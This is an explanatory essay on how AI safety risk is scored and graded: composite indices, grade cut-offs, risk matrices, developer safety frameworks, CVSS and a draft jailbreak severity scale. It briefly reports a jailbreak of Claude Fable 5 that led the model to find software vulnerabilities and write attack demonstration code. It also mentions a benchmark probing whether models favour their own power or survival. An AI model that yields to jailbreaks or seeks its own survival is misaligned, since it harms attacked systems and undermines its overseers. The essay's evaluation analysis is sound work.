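Where a benchmark had no fixed answer key, two AI models graded the replies. Emmerson and colleagues compared them with two human raters using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was 0.78 and 0.79 between the AI graders and the humans, and 0.82 between the two humans. This is good agreement, but the comparison covered fewer than a hundred replies, only five of them about loss of control. On manipulation, one grader's agreement with the humans fell to 0.66. The graders also come from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose own models lead the ranking.

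A human rater checked 96 altered items and judged that 83 per cent still tested the original harm. For manipulation, only half of the paraphrases did. Altered items that no longer test the harm distort the worst-case score more than the average. If one version of an item has become harmless and a grader still marks the model down for answering it, that version determines the worst-case score for the whole item.

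The published company scores are consistent with a plain average at each further step, from benchmarks to categories and from categories to the total. This gives some benchmarks far more influence than others. The loss-of-control category has only one benchmark, a set of multiple-choice questions testing whether the model picks answers that favour its own power, resources or survival, so that benchmark makes up a quarter of the total. The manipulation category has 11 benchmarks, each worth about 2 per cent of the total. One compares how a model rates democratic and autocratic leaders, which is only loosely related to manipulation.

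The index leaves out its test of unnecessary refusals because that test doesn't measure risk. The test uses legitimate security questions, and Mistral's models scored 98.8 on it while Anthropic's scored 54.6. Anthropic ranks first on the overall index and Mistral ranks last.

### Counting capability against a model

Readers of the Systemic Risk Index can also choose how much a model's capability lowers its score. The formula is

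score(w) = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

where s is the safety score, c is a general capability score from Artificial Analysis, and w is a weight that the reader sets with a slider. It is a weighted geometric mean of how safely the model behaves and how far it falls short of full capability. For a model with s = 80 and c = 60, the score is 80 at w = 0, about 56.6 at w = 0.5, and 40 at w = 1, where its behaviour no longer counts at all.

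There is a good argument for including capability in the score. If two models each help with one harmful request in five, but one gives working instructions and the other gives nonsense, the first can do more severe harm. A capability score also adds information that a safety score lacks. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' general capability and their safety.

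The counterargument is that general capability is a poor measure of severity. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, an external study for the European Commission, points out that a model below the frontier can still help with a nuclear attack or a cyberattack. A model can also become more capable by improving at translation, which does not make it more dangerous.

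The formula can also rank a weak model that misbehaves above a more capable one that never does. At w = 0.5, a model with a perfect safety score (s = 100) and a capability of c = 60 scores 63.2, while a model with s = 45 and c = 10 scores 63.6. Multiplying the shortfall in safety by capability, as (100 − s) × c / 100, would avoid this. The first model would then have a risk of zero and the second 55 × 10 / 100 = 5.5, while the model with s = 80 and c = 60 would have 20 × 60 / 100 = 12. Under this rule, greater capability raises a model's risk only in proportion to how much it misbehaves.

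Another option is to keep the capability and safety measurements separate. Vanschoren proposes using capability mainly as a first screen, so that models above a threshold, or meant for sensitive uses, go on to more expensive safety tests. Concordia AI, which runs a risk monitor covering 15 developers, calculates a Risk Index from capability and safety but also lists the models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, the highest Risk Index rose 31 per cent in a year for cyber offence and 50 per cent for loss of control. Over the same period, reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were far more capable than other models and about equally safe. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that the indices had risen severalfold by the second version of the monitor in July 2026. The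 combined index alone doesn't show whether models are behaving worse or have only become more capable.

### CORTEX

Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, proposed a composite that rates types of failure instead of models. They sorted more than 1,200 reported AI incidents into 29 groups, such as prompt injection and leaks of personal data, and gave each group a score from 0 to 1 for a particular kind of system. The default formula is

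score = 0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R

U is calculated from likelihood and impact, each rated up to 5. The other five terms describe the system's setting: the sensitivity of its use (C), governance (G), technical exposure (T), exposure to the public (E) and the risk left after safeguards (R). For a general-purpose chatbot, these five terms add up to 0.438. Prompt injection has a likelihood of 5 and an impact of 4, so U is 0.909, which adds 0.318 to the score. The total is 0.756, which is rated "High".

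Because the formula adds its terms, a chatbot failure with a likelihood of zero still scores 0.438, which CORTEX classes as "Low". The chatbot's highest possible score is 0.770, so it can't reach the "Minimal" or "Critical" levels, whatever the incident data. For face recognition in public places, the setting terms alone add up to 0.595, so a failure that never happens would count as "Moderate". If likelihood multiplied the whole score, as the usual definition of risk implies, a failure with a likelihood of zero would score zero in both cases.

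Two other details work against the formula's purpose, and neither is visible in a precise-looking score such as 0.756. CORTEX assigns higher values of G to organisations with audited, mature processes, so better governance can raise the risk score. The curve for U is meant to emphasise the most serious combinations of likelihood and impact, but it flattens at the top. Raising likelihood times impact from 5 to 10 adds 0.25 to U, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.04.

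### The dispute over single scores

Some researchers would rather not publish a single number. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues conclude that no single safety ability can sum up their eight benchmarks, and recommend reporting distinct abilities separately. Vanschoren writes that a simple numerical score is not enough for a complete risk profile. The OECD, which publishes many composite indices about governments, acknowledges that users often misinterpret such indices because they can't see how the publisher produced them.

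The usual reply is that readers will form a single judgement anyway. A hospital choosing one chatbot must weigh fraud against self-harm. If the evaluator doesn't do this openly, the buyer will do it privately or take the ranking from a news story, and nobody will be able to check the weights. The OECD also cites the view that interpreting a composite is much easier than finding a common trend across many separate indicators.

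This reply is convincing for buyers, who need a ranking, but weaker for regulators, who can set a minimum in each category and don't need to combine them. It also doesn't show that everybody should use the same weights. Emmerson and colleagues let readers change the settings. This makes the assumptions visible, but it also lets a developer quote whichever setting suits it best.

How much the weights affect the ranking depends on the systems being compared. On the Systemic Risk Index, Anthropic has the highest worst-case score in all four categories and Mistral has the lowest, so they come first and last under any weights, but third place is less certain.

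| Company | Weapons | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Manipulation | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 65.4 | 71.2 | 60.2 | 41.4 | 59.6 | 58.4 | 41.4 |
| Z.ai | 62.8 | 61.1 | 65.0 | 48.1 | 59.3 | 58.9 | 48.1 |

xAI is ahead on the arithmetic mean, which the index uses, and Z.ai is ahead on the other two. A reader who cares most about cyberattacks has reason to prefer xAI, and one who cares most about loss of control has reason to prefer Z.ai. An index could rank the companies whose places hold under any reasonable weights and print the rest as tied.

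## Turning a score into a grade or level

A cut-off hides every difference within a level and makes small differences at the border look larger. The Alignment Index in EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* scores AI models out of 100 and gives an A from 80, a B from 65, a C from 50 and a D below that. In its table of 17 models, every model from 2nd to 16th place has a B. GPT-5.5, with 76 points, gets the same grade as DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, with 65. Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent, only five points lower at 60, gets a C.

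People accept the drawbacks of turning a score into a grade because they have to act on the result. A hospital either buys a chatbot or doesn't, and a regulator either allows a release or blocks it, so someone has to set a cutoff. Near the cutoff, a very small change in the evidence can decide the grade. OpenAI's C from the Future of Life Institute is 0.02 points short of a C+. If one of the seven reviewers had graded OpenAI one step higher throughout, its average would have risen by about 0.04, enough for a C+.

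### How often a borderline model gets the wrong grade

Suppose an evaluator downgrades any model that fails more than 5 per cent of 400 test prompts, which means 21 or more. An invented model has a true failure rate of 4 per cent, so it deserves to keep its grade. It will fail 16 prompts on average, but a sample can be unlucky. If the evaluator draws the prompts independently, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 3.9. Twenty-one failures is therefore only about 1.3 standard deviations above the average. The exact chance of a wrong downgrade is

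P(21 or more failures) = Σ C(400, k) × 0.04^k × 0.96^(400−k), summed over k from 21 to 400, ≈ 0.127

or roughly one in eight. The table gives the chance of a downgrade for other true rates, and for a test with four times as many prompts.

| True failure rate | Downgraded, 400 prompts | Downgraded, 1,600 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 4% | 13% | 2% |
| 5% | 44% | 47% |
| 6% | 77% | 95% |

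Using more prompts makes the grade much more reliable for models at 4 and 6 per cent, but the grade of a model exactly on the cut-off is close to a coin toss whatever the sample size. Repeated testing makes at least one wrong grade more likely for a model near the cut-off. If the evaluator tests the unchanged 4 per cent model every quarter, with 400 fresh prompts each time, the chance of at least one wrong downgrade in a year is about 42 per cent.

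The evaluator could be more lenient and downgrade only at 24 or more failures. The model with a true failure rate of 4 per cent would then lose its grade only about 3 per cent of the time, but a model with a true failure rate of 6 per cent would keep its grade 47 per cent of the time, up from 23 per cent. Which error is worse depends on the harm being tested. For rude language, a wrong downgrade may be worse than a missed one, but for biological weapons a missed downgrade is surely worse.

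These figures are also optimistic, because real test prompts are often variants of one another. If an evaluator writes 40 basic requests and ten variants of each, a model that fails one variant will probably fail several others, so the 400 prompts carry less information than 400 unrelated ones. An evaluator can print a range of grades to warn readers, as on Tern 2's label, but a buyer whose rule is "B or better" still has to decide whether a "C (B–C)" qualifies.

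### Absolute and relative cut-offs

EuroSafeAI uses absolute cut-offs, so a model needs 80 points for an A regardless of how other models perform. A relative cut-off compares the model with other systems. The main example is AILuminate, a set of safety benchmarks from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI tests. The official safety test gives a chatbot 12,000 hidden prompts in each language, 1,000 for each of 12 hazards. A group of AI models then judges which responses break the benchmark's rules. The grade depends on how the chatbot's share of rule-breaking responses compares with a reference system's.

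| Grade | Violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% of all responses, whatever the reference |
| Very Good | Less than half as many as the reference |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times as many |
| Poor | More than 3 times as many |

The reference comes from models that almost anyone can run, defined as those with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. MLCommons takes the two such models with the fewest violations and uses the worse of their scores, so at least two small open models can always get Good or better. If those two had violation rates of 4 and 6 per cent, the reference would be 6 per cent and Good would run from 3 to 9 per cent. If better small models were released with rates of 1 and 2 per cent, Good would run from 1 to 3 per cent, and a chatbot that stayed at 5 per cent would drop from Good to Fair.

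MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* rates 4 of 15 systems Very Good in English, 8 Good, 2 Fair and 1 Poor. The systems date from 2024, so the list is of little use to today's buyer, but it shows how the scale works in practice. Mistral Large is Fair on its own and Good with a filter on its output. Google's Gemma 2 9b is Very Good in English but only Good in MLCommons' French results. Gemma may be less safe in French, but the reference could also be stronger in French, and the two grades can't separate these explanations.

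A grade also doesn't show how many violations it allows. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* puts the borders between grades at violation rates of 0.1, 7.7, 23.1 and 46.3 per cent. The first is fixed, and the others are half, one and a half and three times the reference system's rate, which must therefore have been about 15.4 per cent. A system with violations in more than a fifth of its responses could still be Good. Under attack, 35 of the 39 systems lost at least one grade, and 29 of those lost exactly one. A fall from Good to Fair could mean that violations rose from 23 to 24 per cent, or from 8 to 46.

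"Good" is therefore a comparison, and the best two small open models would still be Good if every small open model were dangerous. Readers will probably take it as a judgement, though, and MLCommons has encouraged both readings. Its *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes Good in one answer as a "competitive level of safety" and in the next as the "minimum acceptable level of safety", in each case "given the present state of the art". The scale supports only the first description, because the second requires a decision about how much harm people should tolerate, which can't be made by comparing chatbots.

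Relative grades do cancel out part of the AI judges' error, because the same judges also mark the reference system. MLCommons tuned the judges to miss as few violations as possible, so they wrongly flag many harmless responses. The error that remains can still change a grade. Suppose the judges flag 2 per cent of harmless responses. A chatbot with a true violation rate of 1 per cent would score about 3 per cent, and a reference system with a true rate of 3 per cent would score about 5 per cent. The true ratio is 0.33, which is Very Good, but the measured ratio is 0.6, which is Good.

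The absolute grade, Excellent, has no such protection. With those judges, a flawless chatbot would get a violation rate of 2 per cent, twenty times the limit of 0.1 per cent. For a single hazard tested with 1,000 prompts, one violation is enough to reach that limit. None of the 15 English systems or the 39 systems in the jailbreak test reached Excellent. MLCommons intended the grade as a target beyond current systems, but this bias in the judges could prevent even a system that deserved the grade from getting it.

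A relative grade is more useful to a buyer who has to choose among the products on sale this month. A regulator setting a legal minimum needs an absolute grade, because a product doesn't become more dangerous when a competitor improves.

### When most products reach the top

Absolute cut-offs become less useful as products improve. The EU's energy label originally ran from A to G. As appliances became more efficient, the EU added A+, A++ and A+++ at the top instead of moving the borders between classes. By the end of the 2010s, according to the European Commission (2021), products were concentrated in the top classes and the classes below D were almost empty. Shoppers still read an A as a very good mark. EUbusiness' *Consumer goods to get simpler EU energy labels* reports that fewer than one consumer in four understood that an A+ refrigerator was the least efficient kind on the market.

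The Commission also cites surveys in which consumers found the difference between A++ and A+++ less meaningful and were more likely to choose efficient products when the scale ran simply from A to G. The surveys covered comprehension and stated choices, so they don't show how much electricity the confusion wasted. But they are enough to reject the usual fix for a crowded scale, which is to add another level at the top.

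The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2017) set the legal framework for returning to an A to G scale. The new labels reached shops on 1 March 2021 for refrigerators, dishwashers, washing machines and televisions, and on 1 September for lamps. The grade boundaries became much stricter. According to The Conversation's *Why are the European energy labels changing again?*, an A+++ appliance would probably become a B or C, an A++ a D or E, and an A+ an F or G. The European Commission (2020) told shoppers that a refrigerator could go from A+++ to C with no change in its efficiency.

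The EU left class A of its energy label empty at the start to leave room for improvement. BEUC's *The new energy label back to the A-G scale!* (2017), a factsheet from European consumer groups, adds that B should be empty too for products that change quickly, such as televisions. According to the European Parliament, the rules require the next rescaling when an estimated 30 per cent of the units sold in a product group are in class A, or 50 per cent are in A and B together. Rescalings should be about ten years apart to limit the burden on suppliers and shops.

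An AI rating could copy the triggers for rescaling, but hardly the interval. Sixteen of EuroSafeAI's 17 models have an A or a B, so its scale would already be overdue for rescaling under the 50 per cent rule, if the rule counted models instead of units sold. But frequent rescaling would cause problems for people who rely on the grades. If a hospital's contract required "B or better", rescaling would make that requirement stricter overnight, and old and new Bs would no longer be comparable. AILuminate's grades have the same problem, because its cut-offs can move whenever MLCommons adopts a new reference. MLCommons ties every official score to a numbered version of the benchmark, so a careful reader can at least tell which scale applied.

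### Likelihood and severity in one grid

A risk matrix applies cut-offs to two scores instead of one, usually the likelihood of a harm and its severity, and assigns a level to each combination. The matrix below is invented, but similar ones are common in large organisations.

| Likelihood per year | Minor: under $1 million | Major: $1–10 million | Severe: over $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely: over 50% | Medium | High | High |
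| Possible: 10–50% | Low | Medium | High |
| Unlikely: under 10% | Low | Low | Medium |

A bank that uses Tern 2 is worried about two failures. The chatbot may promise refunds that the bank then has to honour, which has a 55 per cent chance of happening each year and would cost $1.1 million. It may also leak customer records, which has a 9 per cent chance and would cost $9.5 million. The matrix rates the refunds High and the leak Low. The expected annual losses are 0.55 × 1.1 = $0.605 million for the refunds and 0.09 × 9.5 = $0.855 million for the leak. The leak's expected loss is about 40 per cent larger, but a bank that spends its safety budget only on High risks would ignore it.

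In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox proved that such errors come from the structure of the matrix and can occur even if everyone rates probability and severity correctly. He defined risk as probability times severity and asked when a matrix can guarantee that every risk in its top level is larger than every risk in its bottom level. One necessary condition is that no top-level cell shares an edge with a bottom-level cell.

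Suppose two such cells share an edge where the probability is p and the severity runs from s₁ up to s₂. A risk just inside the top-level cell, near s₁, has a size of about p × s₁. A risk just inside the bottom-level cell, near s₂, has a size of about p × s₂, which is larger, so the matrix ranks the two the wrong way round. The same reasoning holds for any two neighbouring cells with different levels, so every matrix with more than one level misranks some pairs of risks. Cox's condition is necessary but not sufficient. The bank's matrix meets it, since no High cell shares an edge with a Low one, but still ranked the leak below the refunds.

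Another of Cox's conditions is that if the lowest likelihood band extends down to zero, none of its cells can be in the top level, because each contains risks so improbable that their expected loss is almost zero. This is awkward for AI, where a matrix's designer may well want to put "very unlikely, thousands dead" in the top level.

Risk matrices do worst when frequent harms are mild and rare harms are severe. In one of Cox's examples, likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, with a single cut-off at 0.5 on each axis, and the two numbers add up to 0.75 for every hazard. A hazard with 0.375 on both axes is in the low cell, and its risk is 0.375 × 0.375 = 0.14. A hazard with 0.65 and 0.10 gets the middle level because one of its numbers is above 0.5, but its risk is only 0.065. Every hazard in the low cell has a higher risk than every hazard at the middle level, so a manager choosing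 which of two such hazards is worse would do better by picking at random than by using the matrix. Many AI harms seem to follow a similar pattern, with wrong answers every day and disasters that are, hopefully, very rare.

Cox also found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10 per cent. In the other pairs, the two hazards fall in the same level or in levels whose ranges overlap.

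Defenders of the matrix reply that it is a tool for a first discussion, before anyone has probabilities to multiply. If the bank knew that a leak had a 9 per cent chance of costing $9.5 million, it would not need the matrix. They also object to using expected loss as the standard. A regulator may reasonably care more about one accident that kills a thousand people than about a thousand accidents that kill one person each, and a matrix can express that preference.

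Better design also limits ranking errors. Suppose each band covers a factor of ten on both axes, the designer numbers the bands from the bottom, and the level depends on the sum of the two numbers. Each cell then covers a hundredfold range of risk. Cells whose sums differ by one have overlapping ranges, so two risks can be ranked in the wrong order, but only if they differ by less than a factor of ten. Ranking errors can't occur between cells whose sums differ by two or more. This may be good enough for a first sort of risks that span many orders of magnitude.

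The reply works for a workshop, where people can argue about each entry, but much less well for a published label, where readers see only "High" and may misunderstand it even when the matrix is correct. An issuer who has the underlying numbers should calculate the risk from them and apply the cut-offs to the result.

### Levels that trigger safeguards

In AI developers' safety frameworks, a model's level determines what the company has to do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares the published policies of 12 companies. The elements they share include capability thresholds, at which a model would pose severe risk without new safeguards. They also include measures to prevent theft of the model's weights and limits on how the company deploys it.

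The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists the framework versions in force in November 2025: version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The Chinese research institute Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI had published a framework with three coloured zones the same year.

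| Framework | Levels | What a level triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Thresholds such as significant help to people with basic technical training in making weapons of mass destruction | A numbered safeguard standard, such as ASL-3, against misuse and theft of the weights |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: amplifies existing routes to severe harm. Critical: opens up new ones | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well |
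| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Critical capability levels, with alert thresholds set below them | A response plan, and a review of the safety argument before release |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, July 2025 | Green, yellow and red zones | Green: routine release with monitoring. Yellow: stronger safeguards and controlled release. Red: suspension of development or release |

The Shanghai laboratory's zones are the easiest to read because each colour comes with an instruction. The yellow line gives early warning, and the red line marks what the laboratory regards as intolerable. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) placed all the recent models it tested in the green and yellow zones. None crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research.

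Two of the American frameworks have changed since then. Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its framework with version 3.0 in February 2026. The new version separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's system cards now use levels such as CB-1 and CB-2 for chemical and biological weapons. An outsider who wants to compare Opus 5.5 with Claude Opus 4, which was released under ASL-3, has to translate between the two scales.

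OpenAI has put more weight on the stage a model has reached. *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, for use by the company's own staff and for public release. A model needs a review before it moves from one stage to the next, and the company has introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough. Reviewing a model before internal use addresses a weakness of thresholds that apply only at release, since a model can do damage inside the company first. But an outside reader can learn little about how dangerous a model is from the fact that it passed review for internal use, so they still need the capability level.

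### "Above the threshold" or "could not be ruled out"

A developer may assign the same level either because tests show that the model has crossed a threshold or because tests can't rule that out.

The 400-prompt test illustrates the difference. An evaluator must see at least 28 failures to be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is above 5 per cent, and no more than 12 to be equally confident that it is below 5 per cent. A result of 13 to 27 failures is inconclusive. Models in that range stay in the lower level under a rule of "raise the level only on proof", but move up under a rule of "raise it unless you can rule it out". Tests of dangerous capabilities have a much wider inconclusive range, because they often rely on small trials and expert judgement.

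Developers have documented several cases of the second kind:

- In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company explained that it had not established that the model had passed the weapons threshold, but could no longer rule it out as it had for earlier models.
- In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High for biology and chemistry. Its system card called this a precaution, because the company had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.
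- In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High for cybersecurity, again as a precaution and without definitive evidence that it had reached the threshold.

Shanghai AI Laboratory used yellow for two kinds of finding, which a table of coloured cells would not distinguish. It placed most models in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation because tests had shown that they influenced people effectively. For biology and chemistry, it wrote only that it could not rule out that most models belonged there.

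The precautionary reading makes sense for safeguards. If setting the level too low could contribute to an epidemic and setting it too high means some unnecessary filters, a developer should move a model up while its level is in doubt. This rule also gives developers a reason to test well, since only good evidence can keep a model at the lower level. If moving up required proof that the model belonged at the higher level, a developer could avoid it by testing badly, because weak tests rarely prove anything.

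The precautionary reading makes models harder to compare. A "High" given because a capability couldn't be ruled out can make a model look as dangerous as one with a demonstrated capability, and it makes a cautious developer look worse than a careless one with the same model. The published level also stays the same when a company's finding changes from "not ruled out" to "measured above", even though the evidence of danger is much stronger. Adding one word after the level, as in "High, measured" or "High, precautionary", would let readers tell the two apart.

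### A common hazard scale

Companies also choose their own thresholds, so one developer's High may not match another's. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a US proposal from November 2026, would have the government set AI hazard levels. The standards institute NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence, national security and health agencies would together define these levels and the safeguards each requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

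The proposal would place federal examiners inside the companies to check, during development, whether each model's safeguards match its risk. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models but would deal only with national security. For AI in high-risk military and intelligence work, the proposal would also require documented risk assessments and independent pre-deployment tests, and would penalise companies that knowingly hide serious risks.

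The proposal models its scale on the Department of Energy's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's biosafety levels. A nuclear facility's category depends mainly on how much radioactive material it holds and what that material could do if it escaped, before safeguards are counted, while a biosafety level, from 1 to 4, describes the precautions a laboratory takes. The two scales are also numbered in opposite directions. Category 1 is the most dangerous kind of nuclear facility and Category 3 the least, but biosafety level 4 requires the strictest precautions, for the most dangerous germs. Someone who sees "AI hazard level 3" on a product would need to know which scale it follows.

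Inspectors can weigh plutonium and apply the same absolute cut-off at every facility. AI models have no comparable quantity, and the agencies would have six months to agree on tests that companies have been revising for years. The agencies could start from the developers' thresholds, which already overlap on help with known biological weapons. China faces the same task, and the first appendix of *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the country's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, sets out principles for grading AI risks.

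A government scale would at least make "level 3" mean the same thing for every American developer, which none of the company frameworks can do. It would also let examiners, rather than developers, decide borderline cases. The proposal does not specify whether, when tests are inconclusive, examiners should keep a model at the lower level until someone proves it is dangerous or raise it until the company proves it is not. Because current tests are so uncertain, that choice could affect more models than the exact cut-offs.

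## Severity codes built from several axes

A severity code, such as the "H2-E3: Medium" invented for Tern 2, shows the rating on each axis and the overall level derived from those ratings. Security teams have used such a code for software flaws for about twenty years, and in 2026 AI developers began adapting the idea to jailbreaks.

### Reading a CVSS string

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Its owner is FIRST, an association of security response teams. In version 3.1, a flaw that anyone on the internet could use to take over a system might have this string:

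CVSS:3.1/AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:U/C:H/I:H/A:H

| Field | What it rates | Meaning here |
|---|---|---|
| AV:N | Attack vector | Network: the attacker can be anywhere on the internet |
| AC:L | Attack complexity | Low: the attack needs no special conditions |
| PR:N | Privileges required | None: the attacker needs no account |
| UI:N | User interaction | None: nobody has to click on anything |
| S:U | Scope | Unchanged: the damage stays within the flawed component's own area of control |
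| C:H | Confidentiality | High: the attacker can read everything |
| I:H | Integrity | High: the attacker can change everything |
| A:H | Availability | High: the attacker can shut the system down |

The rule gives each rating a fixed weight: 0.85 for a network attack, 0.77 for low complexity, 0.85 each for no privileges and no user interaction, and 0.56 for each High impact. The score is then

Impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56)³) ≈ 5.87

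Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

Score = 5.87 + 3.89 = 9.76, rounded up to 9.8

Scores from 9.0 are Critical, from 7.0 High and from 4.0 Medium.

The eight fields allow 2,592 different strings, but there are only 101 possible scores, so very different flaws can share a score. With the first five fields as above, a flaw that lets an attacker read everything but change nothing (C:H/I:N/A:N) scores 7.5, and so does one that only lets the attacker crash the system (C:N/I:N/A:H). A hospital might fix the first flaw sooner on the server that holds its patient records and the second sooner on the one that runs its bed monitors, but it would need the strings to tell the two flaws apart.

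FIRST released version 4.0 in November 2023. The new version dropped Scope, which had caused inconsistent scoring, and replaced it with separate impact ratings for the flawed system and for other systems that the attack reaches. It also split attack complexity into two fields and now distinguishes attacks that only need a user to open a page from those that need the user to do something unusual. The basic string now has eleven ratings instead of eight. The flaw above becomes CVSS:4.0/AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:N/VC:H/VI:H/VA:H/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N and scores 9.3.

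CVSS version 4.0 also labels each score to show which information the rater used. CVSS-B means the rater used only the basic properties of the flaw, while CVSS-BTE means the rater also considered current threats and the user's own environment. Optional fields cover matters such as physical safety but don't affect the score.

### How far raters agree

A code is of little use for comparison if two raters give the same flaw different strings. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024) surveyed 196 CVSS users for *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*. Participants rated certain metrics inconsistently even for very common kinds of flaw, including the top three on a standard list of dangerous software weaknesses. In a follow-up survey of 59 participants, 68 per cent changed their severity ratings for the same flaws. Much of the inconsistency therefore lies within individual raters. Most participants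 knew about the system's problems and still found it useful.

Raters can easily differ in this way over cross-site scripting, one of those three weaknesses. The flaw is in a website, but the attacker's code runs in a visitor's browser. A rater has to decide whether the damage has moved to another component (Scope) and whether opening an infected page counts as user interaction. If the attacker can read and change only a little data, answering "unchanged" and "required" gives a score of 5.4 (Medium), while "changed" and "none" gives 7.2 (High). FIRST publishes guidance on such cases, but raters have to know it and apply it.

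Experience may help raters less than one would hope. *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues, 2018) compared raters with different training and careers, and found that their particular mix of skills mattered more than formal education or years of experience. *Towards Improving CVSS* (Spring, Hatleback and colleagues, 2018) notes that more than half of the participants in that research were not consistently accurate to within four points, while the High and Critical levels together cover only three points.

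The string at least makes the source of a disagreement easy to find. If one team scores a flaw 9.8 and another scores it 8.8, their strings may differ only in UI:N and UI:R, and the teams can then settle whether an attack requires a user to do something, such as click a link.

Even a severity score that everyone agrees on can be a poor guide to which flaws to fix first. Many organisations used CVSS scores for this purpose, and Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites research that found this to be no better than choosing at random. CVSS rates how bad an attack could be but doesn't measure how likely it is. Another system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will use a given flaw in the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, organisations that use EPSS can cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since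 replaced its CVSS-based repair deadlines with a decision framework called SSVC, which takes account of factors such as the likelihood of attack.

### The dispute over Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable's safeguards, and it disagreed with Anthropic about how serious this was. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, quotes Anthropic's description of "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" backed only by "verbal evidence". The administration called the source a "highly credible trusted partner", which is a reason to believe the report but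 is little evidence of how severe the jailbreak was.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbroken model had identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code to demonstrate an attack. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models, many could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration. The company still trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

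Anthropic complained that developers had no agreed standard for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, and that governments had none for deciding when to act. It cited CVSS as a precedent and began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale after Fable returned to service. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (None, or Informational), CJS-1 (Low), CJS-2 (Medium), CJS-3 (High) and CJS-4 (Critical). The rater scores each jailbreak on four axes.

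| Axis | Lowest rating | Highest rating |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Nothing beyond existing tools | Work of expert quality, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth: how many distinct attack tasks it works on | A single vulnerability | Many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization: how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
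| Discoverability: how easily an attacker can obtain it | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it secret | Already public |

Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns expertise in handling language models. If a jailbreak produces many answers and only an expert could pick out the ones that work, its capability gain is lower, because the attacker still has to supply the expertise.

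The scoring has four steps:

1. The rater scores capability gain. If it is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.
2. Otherwise, the rater scores the other three axes.
3. The rater adds the four scores and looks up the provisional level for the total.
4. The rater may raise the level if the result seems to understate the real risk, but may not lower it.

The stop rule keeps trivial findings off the list. Without it, a famous jailbreak that works every time on every task would get a high total even if it revealed only what a textbook contains. The fourth step allows a higher level when one axis matters far more than the total reflects, such as when a jailbreak works only once but uncovers a new, critical flaw in very widely used software. It also allows a higher level when the developer can't fix the problem soon or when the jailbreak becomes much worse in combination with another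 one.

Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a flaw in the widely used logging software Log4j. In all three of its examples, a jailbroken model finds the flaw. Two involve an imaginary model jailbroken in December 2021, when no other tool can find Log4Shell, so the jailbreak is severe. The third is set today, when every scanner can detect it, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

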